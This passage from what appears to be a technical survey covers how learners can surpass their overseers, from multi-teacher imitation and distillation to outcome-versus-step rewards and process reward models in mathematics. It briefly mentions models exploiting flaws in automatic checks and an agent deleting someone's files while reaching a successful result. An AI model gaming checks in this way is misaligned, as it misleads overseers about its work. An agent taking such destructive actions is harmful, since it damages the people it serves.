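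Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, looked for a rule that finds such combinations. Following whichever overseer has the highest value in the current state is never worse than the best single overseer. At the start of the water report, however, the two values are tied at 7, and a learner that happens to follow the economist first still ends at 7. Their alternative looks one action ahead and chooses

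$$a=\arg\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\max_k V^{k}(s')\Big],$$

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and V^k(s′) is the score that overseer k would still earn from there. Writing the first chapter like the chemist gives 5 + 5 = 10, and writing it like the economist gives 2 + 5 = 7. With a single overseer, this rule still improves on her wherever her own values show a better action, while the simpler rule only reproduces her.

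Their algorithm, MAMBA, learns the values from experience. The learner writes up to a random point, a randomly chosen overseer finishes, and the algorithm records the rewards without needing to see the overseer's actions. If the learner's class contains the look-ahead policy, its average performance eventually matches or exceeds that of the best overseer. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that sampling overseers uniformly wastes many rounds, and that MAMBA is not robust when all of them are poor. The paper's algorithm adds the learner to the set of overseers, so the learner can build on its own best behaviour where no other overseer does well.

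### Learning from when the overseer steps in

All these methods need a score for the finished work. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaces that score with the overseer's decision to intervene. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates her learns to brake at the last moment rather than avoid the situation altogether. RLIF instead gives the action just before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other action 0, then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that makes interventions rare.

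The overseer doesn't have to act well, but she has to step in at roughly the right times. In one set of simulations, she intervened about 95% of the time when the learner's action scored clearly worse than her own on a separate value function. That function could reflect much better judgment than her actions did. On simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks, RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best DAgger variants, and its lead grew as the overseer's actions got worse. Luo and colleagues also trained a real robot on camera-based manipulation tasks with a person intervening.

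This reward measures the absence of interventions. If the analyst fails to notice a wrong lead level, the learner gets the same reward for it as for a correct one.

### Combining a teacher with final scores

Much of the 2026 work on language-model agents combines on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on the final result. *SMOPD* (2026) explains why both are needed. Distillation can't take the learner past the teacher, because the training signal disappears once the learner's probabilities match the teacher's. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, but it starts slowly. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, compares several attempts at the same task, so the learner gets no training signal when they all fail. A learner that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of failing eight attempts in a row.

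The simplest combination maximises the expected score minus λ times the learner's divergence from the teacher. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) uses the standard solution to this problem, which gives each complete response y a probability of

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a successful response scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the teacher succeeds 40% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the ideal learner succeeds 83% of the time. As λ approaches zero, its success rate approaches 100%, and it produces the successful responses in the same proportions as the teacher does. So in principle, the learner can surpass its teacher while still closely resembling it.

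Actual training follows gradients and may not reach that solution. *RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two signals agree early on and conflict later. Let g be the gradient of the expected score and h the gradient of the gap from the teacher. Joint training moves the learner along g − λh, so the gap changes at a rate of ⟨g, h⟩ − λ‖h‖². Once the gap stops shrinking, ⟨g, h⟩ must be at least λ‖h‖². So unless h is close to zero, raising the score now means moving away from the teacher.

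Yu and colleagues drop the teacher when the gap stops shrinking and the learner succeeds at least 90% as often. Their teacher was a model the same size as the learner, but unlike the learner it could read written notes on useful skills and had practised using them. The table gives the success rates of 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

| Training | Success rate |
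|---|---|
| Teacher, with notes | 79.7% |
| Distillation alone | 74.2% |
| GRPO alone | 75.0% |
| Both throughout | 82.8% |
| Both, then GRPO alone | 93.8% |

Exactly when the teacher is dropped seems to matter less than dropping it at all. Other thresholds, which dropped it between steps 55 and 95, gave 89.1% to 91.4% with no clear trend. The comparison with GRPO also makes the method look better than it should, since GiGPO, a stronger reinforcement-learning method without a teacher, reached 92.2% on the same tasks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the lead over GiGPO was larger, at 77.3% to 69.5%. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) also withdraws the teacher permanently once the learner is competent enough, and its learners then surpassed the teacher in all three test environments.

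A learner can outperform its teacher for a while even without a final score. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model on ALFWorld by distillation alone. Its success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, above its teacher's 68.9%, then fell to 73.7%. They explain the rise and fall with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds 69% of the time. The learner starts at 99% on one and 10% on the other. If distillation improves the weak decision faster than it worsens the strong one, the learner's success rate climbs to 82% before settling at the teacher's 69%.

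Measurements on ALFWorld fit this account. When Zhong and colleagues tracked successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured, a Qwen learner's average probability of taking them fell by two-thirds within five updates. They then used the final result to protect such actions. If a run succeeds and the teacher gives an action a lower probability than the learner does, their method ignores the teacher on that action and raises the action's probability whenever it drops below 50%. The Gemma learner finished at 88.9%, and the Qwen learner at 91.0% against its teacher's 80.0%. The rule also protects useless actions in successful runs, because one result for the whole run doesn't show which actions helped.

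The teacher's advice can also be wrong for this particular learner, as on the narrow cliff road that only the expert can drive. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a small step towards the teacher raises the expected score when the teacher tends to prefer actions after which the learner itself finishes well. If the learner averages 80 points on the safe road and 20 on the narrow one, following the teacher onto the narrow road on a further 10% of drives lowers its expected score by 6 points. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) therefore weights the teacher's actions by their advantage when the learner continues from there, and estimates that advantage from the final scores of the learner's own runs.

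A teacher can even be weaker than the learner. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses what a weak model learned in post-training only to rescale the updates that the strong learner derives from final scores. The scores and the learner's capacity therefore limit how good the learner can become. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses several copies of one model as teachers, each improved by reinforcement learning in a different domain. It trains the original model to extrapolate from them by moving further in the directions in which they changed. The resulting model outperformed these specialists, but the information about what counts as better still came from the rewards used to train them.

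### What the overseer's choices leave out

The analyst's choices alone cannot show a learner how to outperform her reliably. She writes prose reports with monthly averages whether the scoring rule gives such reports the highest marks or would give 100 points to individual readings on a map. Her demonstrations and corrections are identical under both rules, so any method that relies on them alone must treat the two cases alike. A learner can remove her random slips by assuming that her most frequent choice is right, but that assumption doesn't help with mistakes she makes every time. Zhong and colleagues' distilled learner did surpass its teacher, but finding the best version required measuring how often each version succeeded.

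The learner lacks information about which results are better, and someone who could not produce those results can still supply it. An analyst who has never written a 100-point report may still recognise one, or notice when a draft is going wrong. The learner is then limited by her ability to judge reports rather than her ability to write them. If she can't see a flaw in the finished report, her score gives the learner no reason to avoid it.

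## When is a final judgment enough?

A final judgment can teach the learner to write reports that the analyst could not have written. But the learner has to infer which of its choices led to the score, a problem known as credit assignment.

Suppose a report involves 20 choices with two options each, and the analyst accepts it only if every choice is right. A learner that gets each choice right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1 attempt in 87, since 0.8²⁰ is 0.0115. A few hundred attempts give it several accepted reports to learn from. A learner that guesses gets each choice right 50% of the time and succeeds about once in a million attempts. From each rejection, it learns only that at least one choice was wrong.

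If the analyst marked every choice, the guessing learner could find all 20 right options from a single report. If the analyst gave only a total, with one point for each right choice, the learner could find them in 21 reports by writing one, then changing one choice at a time and checking whether the total rose or fell. The difficulty therefore depends on how the final score combines the steps. It also depends on coverage, which is how well the data or the current policy reaches the states and actions that a good policy would use.

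### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a learner can reconstruct missing step rewards from a fixed set of scored trajectories when each score is the sum of those rewards. The learner searches a class 𝓡 of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards sum most closely to the observed scores, measured by squared error. It then uses this function, r̂, to assign a reward to every step of some new trajectories, and passes them to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

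The theorem assumes that 𝓡 contains the true reward function and that totals lie between 0 and 1. Let J_r̂(π) be the score that policy π would get under the fitted rewards. With n scored trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The coefficient C_sa measures coverage one step at a time. For each state and action, it divides the probability that π reaches that state and takes that action at a given step by the same probability for the policy that generated the data, then takes the largest of these ratios. An older approach compares the probabilities of whole trajectories, which can give an exponentially larger number. Suppose the data come from guessing on the 20 choices, the new policy always picks the right option, and the state records only which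 choice comes next. The new policy takes each right option twice as often as the data do, so C_sa is 2. The ratio for the all-correct trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million.

The smaller number is enough even though errors in the fitted rewards could cancel in the totals. Suppose r̂ gives 5 points too many to one version of the contaminants chapter and 5 too few to one version of the costs chapter. A report with both versions gets the correct total. But if the data combine chapters freely, that version of the contaminants chapter also appears with other versions of the costs chapter, and those totals are wrong by 5. The errors cancel in every report only if r̂ adds the same amount to every version of the contaminants chapter and subtracts that amount from every version of the costs chapter, and that doesn't change which report is best.

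The proof generalises this argument. If trajectories in the data often pass through a state, the error they accumulate on the way there must be nearly the same whichever route they take, and so must the error accumulated afterwards. States without this property are rare in the data, and they are at most C_sa times as common under the new policy.

Learning from a single total still takes more data than learning from step rewards. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) studied tasks with H steps, each worth up to one point. They proved that, when coverage is good, learning from totals takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε points of the best policy. The corresponding lower bound with step rewards is of order H³/ε². For 100 steps and a target of one point, these come to 100 million and 1 million trajectories,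 ignoring constants. The extra factor of H appears even in a task with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so it comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number.

### What the coverage assumption hides

A language model's state includes everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single states and actions is then the same as covering whole trajectories, because the last state contains the entire text. In the 20-choice example, C_sa rises from 2 to about a million. The theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that a reasonable amount of data is enough. Standard guarantees for step rewards in fixed data use the same coefficient, so they become just as weak. The two signals are equal in this sense, but that doesn't make final scores sufficient for language models.

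The learner could do better if it could treat many different texts as equivalent for scoring. Ren and Xie mention weaker notions of coverage that consider only the differences that change the candidate functions' values. If the score for a costs chapter never depends on the wording of the contaminants chapter, the data need not contain every combination of the two chapters' wordings.

The basic method also needs data that cover every policy the learner might choose, since a bad policy could look good in a region with no data. A pessimistic version evaluates each policy with an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data, so it needs good coverage only of the best policy.

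Ren and Xie also show that learning can take far more data when the score is not a sum. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step does, a learner with fixed data can need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when C_sa is at most 2 and the effects of actions are predictable. For 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 trajectories to bring the expected loss below one eighth of the maximum score. Nearly all the trajectories are failures and look alike to the learner.

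A pass-or-fail verdict can formally be written as a sum of step rewards in which only the last can be nonzero. But the last state must then contain everything the verdict depends on, and coverage becomes exponentially poor again. Many mathematical problems are closer to this case than to a report with a mark for each chapter, since one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong.

### Comparing two finished drafts

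The result for fixed data extends to an analyst who only says which of two drafts is better. Jia and colleagues assume that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which she prefers draft τ to draft τ′ with probability

$$\Pr(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{e^{r(\tau)}+e^{r(\tau')}} .$$

The learner now fits step rewards that make her observed choices most likely. It can't determine whether all drafts deserve 10 more points, but that doesn't affect which policy is best. The error still depends on C_sa and grows only polynomially with H. Ren and Xie find the same leading dependence on horizon and coverage as for numerical scores.

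Comparisons become less informative when the drafts differ greatly. Under this model, she prefers a draft that is 1 point better 73% of the time and one that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time. Her answers barely distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10, because she nearly always picks the better draft in both cases. The error bound therefore grows exponentially with the range of scores. The model also makes the strong assumption that a person's inconsistencies are random and follow this formula.

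### When the learner collects its own data

A learner that writes its own drafts can look for missing information instead of depending on someone else's data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia et al., 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting. In each round, the algorithm picks the most optimistic combination of step rewards and values that still fits the scores collected so far. For every h from 1 to H, the learner follows the resulting policy for the first h steps, and a fixed reference policy finishes the sequence. Scores lower than the combination predicted count against it in the next round.

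The number of attempts needed to come within ε of the best policy is of order

$$\frac{C_{cov}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

multiplied by a term for the size of the function classes. C_cov is the coverage that the best possible data set for the task would provide. The learner doesn't have to possess that data set, but the task must allow one with good coverage. The result is within a factor of about H of the guarantee for a similar algorithm with step rewards. A simpler version works when actions have predictable effects, as they do when a language model adds a token, and a further version learns from preferences.

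The algorithm has to choose the rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and then optimising against them can leave a learner permanently stuck. In their example, every opening earns 20 points, one ending earns 20 more and another earns 19. Drafts with the second ending always score 39. These scores also fit a wrong estimate, in which openings earn nothing, the first ending earns 38 and the second 39. A learner using this estimate keeps writing the second ending and never tries the first, which would score 40.

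They also constructed a two-step problem in which step rewards make learning easy and totals make it practically impossible. The learner has to find a hidden direction v in a space with d dimensions. It picks a direction a from a large set, and the inner product ⟨a, v⟩ measures how close the guess is. The rewards at the two steps are

$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-b)\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

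The first reward rises as the guess gets closer, and the second falls. Either one would guide the learner towards v, as in a game of hot and cold. In the total, however, the two ⟨a, v⟩ terms cancel:

$$r_1+r_2=\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-b).$$

With b = 2/3 and a suitably spread-out set of directions, every wrong guess has an expected total of 2/3 and only the exact answer has 7/9, so the learner can do little better than try the directions one by one. In 100 dimensions, there can be more than 600 million directions. With step rewards, the number of attempts needed grows only like d², which is 10,000 when d = 100.

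This doesn't contradict the positive result, because each direction leads to its own state, which makes C_cov enormous. Step rewards help because they follow a simple pattern that lets the learner generalize to directions it hasn't tried, and that pattern is lost in the total. Exact cancellation is contrived, but partial cancellation seems more plausible. For example, an opening might make a report easier to start but harder to finish.

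### How far back a score is informative

The distance between a choice and the final score also matters. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how many final results it takes to tell whether an early step was good or bad. The number depends on how much the later steps obscure the early step's effect on the result.

For example, suppose a draft is either on track or off track, and each further step has a 5% chance of switching it to the other state. Compare a draft that starts on track with one that starts off track. After k steps, the gap between their chances of being on track is 0.9^k. It shrinks from 100 percentage points at the start to 12 after 20 steps and half a point after 50. Detecting a half-point gap takes tens of thousands of scored attempts, and every further 50 steps multiplies that number by about 38,000.

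In general, let η be the share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that survives each later step, and let Δ² be the size of that difference at the start. With n final results, the learner can evaluate steps up to roughly

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million results, that is about 110 steps. With η = 0.7 it is 32. Doubling the number of results adds fewer than 7 steps in the first case and 2 in the second.

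Continuing the same unfinished draft many times has limited benefit because all the continuations share its flaws. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations provide about as much information as 5 independent ones.

This limit does not always matter much. If an early mistake has almost no effect on the final score, the learner loses almost nothing by repeating it. But while the learner still finishes badly, a mistake may barely change its score, even though the same mistake will lower the score once the learner finishes well. The limit also matters when the overseer objects to the step itself, as when an agent deletes someone's files on the way to a successful result.

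If the analyst adds intermediate labels by judging the draft every k steps, no choice is more than k steps from the next judgment. In a 300-step task where a judgment is informative about choices up to 110 steps earlier, judgments after steps 100 and 200, along with the final one, bring every choice within range. Each judgment has to cover the whole draft so far, because a verdict on sentence 100 alone would provide little information about sentence 40. Emadi proves that even spacing is best when information fades equally at every step, and that otherwise the labels should be closer together where it fades fastest. With a fixed number of attempts, the number of labels has to grow in proportion to the length of the task.

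Adding up step labels can also give a high score to a learner that usually makes a mistake somewhere. A learner that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 right steps, but only 37% of its attempts are entirely correct. Training on the chance of a flawless attempt avoids this problem but gives a weak signal early on. At 95% accuracy per step, the gradient of that chance is less than 1% as large as the gradient of the sum. Emadi therefore suggests training on the sum first and gradually shifting to the chance of a flawless attempt.

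### From human preferences to checkable answers

Final judgments of language models first came mainly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on the reward model. For many mathematics and programming tasks, a program can check the answer or run tests instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) calls training on checkable answers the dominant approach to post-training such models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach removes the need for a person to judge every answer. However, a model can still learn to exploit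 flaws in the check.

Checkable answers don't solve the credit assignment problem. GRPO usually gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. A useless remark in a successful solution therefore gets credit too, and training relies on many attempts to average out these errors.

Partial credit can make the final score more informative. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search tool. Average exact-match accuracy on seven tests rose from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%, depending on the reward. Rewarding only exact matches produced the lowest result. Two rewards that also gave credit for partly correct answers did better on the same measure in all three repetitions, though the experiment covered only one model and one training set.

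Starting with easier tasks can also help a learner reach harder ones. A learner that gets half of its steps right completes a 5-step task about once in 32 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it completes a 20-step task about once in 8 attempts, up from once in a million. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities as the result of training on solvable problems, which improves the individual steps until longer chains become feasible. This explanation applies only if short and long tasks use the same skills.

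### Does this training go beyond the starting model?

Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable answers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the starting model catches up with the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts, the training mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

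Yue and colleagues questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches models new reasoning abilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Trained models solved more problems than their starting models on one attempt, but fewer when both had many attempts. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), only 0–1% of the problems in two mathematics tests could be solved by the trained model but not the starting model, with up to 1,024 attempts. It also cites findings that a single training example can produce most of the gain from a full data set, and that even spurious rewards can produce much of it. A model could hardly learn much new mathematics from one example, so these findings suggest that the training largely brings out abilities the model already has.

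In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same crossover but interpreted it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The last row shows the results of their own method, which concentrates training on problems the learner rarely or never solves and gives successes less weight.

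| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Focus on rarely solved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

They argue that most ordinary training cannot improve pass@256. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it in 256. Further training on that problem only concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and the resulting loss of variety makes it fail on other problems. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, but more problems that had been solvable no longer were. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult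 tests, because making the failed attempts less likely shifts probability to other approaches.

The evidence that training extends what a model can solve is stronger outside standard mathematics tests. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that navigates mazes from images. On mazes with at least five steps or two turns, the starting model never succeeded, even with 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs, using roughly 300 problems. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 33 problems that the starting model failed within 256 attempts, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. The trained model solved 88.2% with eight attempts, while the starting model solved 85.7% with 256. The starting model was still improving, though.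 Its score rose 2.7 points when the number of attempts doubled from 128 to 256.

Some of the disagreement comes from the test. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues and *AuXSpec* also used a sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens, so a correct solution that begins with an unusual word may never appear. The test can also make a model look more capable than it is. If a problem has ten plausible numerical answers, a model that guesses among them will almost certainly hit the right one in 256 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how many problems a model solves at a stated level of reliability.

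The mathematics tests also leave little room for improvement when the starting model already solves 96% of the problems in 256 attempts. Larger gains seem more likely where the starting model is weak but sometimes succeeds. Together, the results show that training on final answers can extend what a model solves in practice, but can also make it lose rare solutions that the starting model had.

Poor coverage still limits what a model can learn from final judgments. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a lower bound on sampling for any algorithm in its framework that learns from far fewer scores than there are possible responses. The number of samples the algorithm must draw from the model grows with the starting model's coverage coefficient, up to a cap that depends on how strongly training keeps the learner close to that model. *Curriculum Reinforcement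 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for an ordered series of tasks, because standard training gets no signal from the problems that most require new reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists other remedies, including search, tools, demonstrations from another model and step-level feedback.

For the learner that guesses on all 20 choices, one extra verdict after the tenth would replace a search that succeeds once in a million attempts with two searches that each succeed about once in a thousand. The analyst would have to read unfinished drafts to give that verdict, unless a trained step scorer could do it for her.

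## Does judging each reasoning step work better in practice?

A process reward model is trained to score the steps of an unfinished solution, while an outcome reward model predicts only whether the finished solution is right. The main early comparisons of the two used mathematics, where a program can check the answer and people can usually agree on whether a step is valid.

### Three things a step score can mean

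A step score can measure whether the step is correct, how likely the solution is to succeed from there (its value), or how much the step changed that likelihood (its advantage). Suppose a learner has to calculate 19 × 21, which is 399, and gets it right 70% of the time. The table shows one attempt, with invented chances of success.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change in points |
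|---|---|---|---|
| This is twenty-one 19s added together. | Yes | 50% | −20 |
| That equals 19 × 20 + 19. | Yes | 90% | +40 |
| 19 × 20 is 360. | No | 60% | −30 |
| Check: 20 × 20 is 400, so 19 × 20 is 380. | Yes | 95% | +35 |

The first step is correct but makes success less likely, because this learner tends to lose count in long additions. The third step is wrong but has a higher value than the first, because by then the learner is close to the answer and often checks its arithmetic. The third step's advantage is lower than the first's, because advantage excludes earlier progress.

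The correctness of a step is hard to define. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition and proposes one. A solution reaches the right answer if all its steps are correct, and a wrong answer if any step is incorrect. It follows that a step is correct if at least one solution containing it reaches the right answer. By this definition "19 × 20 is 360" is correct, because the learner can still notice the mistake and reach the right answer, 399. The definition suits solutions that never revise earlier steps, but reasoning models now write solutions that do.

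### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They gave one version of the model five worked examples, then repeatedly trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They trained another version on solutions written by people. Each version generated 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected among them. Annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answer was right.

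| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers as training on judgments of each step, and it needed one to four tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But it also produced more bad reasoning. In one solution, the learner reached the right number of face masks after writing that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

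The first two rows compare final judgments with demonstrations. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of step labels, and they differ by less than one point on both measures. The figures for wrong steps are also noisy. Annotators checked 200 solutions per model, and the 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both raters or just one had to object.

The gap is small partly because the outcome reward model had largely learned to check steps, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

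Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more step labels, on harder problems from MATH, a competition-level set. Their PRM800K data set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved towards the solution, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise, so the labels combined correctness with something like advantage. In an early phase, labellers built solutions one step at a time, and many of these stalled in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. Later, labellers worked through finished solutions and stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

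A fixed model based on GPT-4 then generated up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

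The comparison was not controlled, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues then ran a smaller controlled comparison, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels worked better at every amount of data. Final verdicts from the large model also worked better than automatic answer checks, which pass any solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. The trend suggested that a few step labels are about as useful as many final verdicts, which would explain why Uesato and colleagues, with only 1,560 annotated solutions, found so little difference.

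### Step labels without people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with repeated completions. A language model finishes the solution eight times from each step. The step gets a good label if at least one completion reaches the known answer. A softer label is the share of completions that succeed.

These labels estimate a step's value, not its correctness, and the estimate depends on the model that completes the solution. If the model recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, that step has a 34% chance of getting a good label with 4 completions and a 57% chance with 8, and it is almost certain to get one with 64. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, the labels were 86% accurate with 4 completions and less accurate with more. Correct steps in hard problems can also get bad labels. If the model succeeds from a correct step only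 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all 8 completions fail and the step is labeled bad.

The labels were still useful for training a model to choose among solutions. Given 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Math-Shepherd chose a correct answer for 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model. On the easier GSM8K, the scores were 93.2% and 91.8%. Math-Shepherd also beat a reward model trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their larger data set and partly to PRM800K's use of solutions from GPT-4, which makes different mistakes from a Llama model.

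*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the source of the labels matters much more for some uses than for others. The researchers trained one reward model on completion labels, one on labels from a large language model that judged each step, and one on PRM800K. They then gave each model two tests. The first was to choose among eight solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The second was to find the first wrong step in a solution, or to recognise that there was none. The second test's score, F1, is high only if a model does well on both flawed and flawless solutions.

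| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answer chosen | Finding errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three models rank in the opposite order in the two columns. A reward model that predicts the final answer will readily choose a solution with a right answer and a broken argument, and the first test counts that as a success. On olympiad problems, the model trained on completions accepted only 41% of the flawless solutions, while the one trained on human labels accepted 87%. In the first test, simple majority voting scored 66.2%, better than all three models.

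Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the completions and the judging model agreed on the location of the error. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting reward model found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Generating the completions also takes a lot of computation, which *SCAN* (2025) addresses along with the noise. At 8 completions per step, labelling 860,000 ten-step solutions takes almost 69 million completions.

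### A step score that leaves the goal unchanged

Training on step scores pushes a learner to maximize their total. Jia and colleagues also proved that the advantage function of any policy μ is safe to use as a step reward, because the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true score.

The proof takes one line from the performance difference lemma, with μ in the place of the overseer:

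$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

The left side is the total reward a learner π receives when the rewards are advantages. J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so it shifts every learner's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. This holds whether μ is an expert or a novice.

The same holds for a single text, such as the calculation of 19 × 21. The four changes add up to −20 + 40 − 30 + 35 = 25, which is the final 95 minus the initial 70. Writing 399 adds another 5, for a total of 30. Any route to the right answer earns the same 30 points, and a wrong answer loses 70 however the learner reaches it, so padding and detours gain nothing. If the learner were rewarded for the values instead of the changes, the four steps would earn 50 + 90 + 60 + 95 = 295 points, and writing the second step twice would earn 90 more.

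Values can mislead even when every solution has the same length. Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample. In the version here, the first step is choosing data, the second is choosing a format, and the original scores are multiplied by 90.

| | Map | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Individual readings | 90 | 0 |
| Monthly averages | 60 | 45 |

Let μ be a writer who uses the readings and always writes prose, and so scores 0. Under μ, starting with readings has a value of 0 and starting with averages has a value of 45. The value of the second choice is the score in the table. A learner rewarded with the sum of these values gets 0 + 90 = 90 for readings with a map and 45 + 60 = 105 for averages with a map, so it chooses averages with a map and scores 60 instead of 90.

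When each step is scored by its advantage, readings with a map total 0 + 90 = 90. Averages with a map total 45 + 15 = 60, where the map adds only 15 because prose would have scored 45 anyway. Both totals match the true scores. But the learner has to maximise the sum. If it maximises only the first step, averages win by 45 to 0 under either kind of reward.

In practice the advantages are estimates. If their typical error is ε (the root of the mean squared error), and the learner falls short of the highest possible total by ε_alg, its true score is within

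$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

of the best policy's. C measures how well the states used to fit the estimates cover those that any policy might reach. For a 20-step solution with C = 4, an error of one percentage point per step already allows a loss of 80 points. The theorem identifies the right quantity to estimate, but it gives little assurance about a learned scorer.

### Measuring progress with another model

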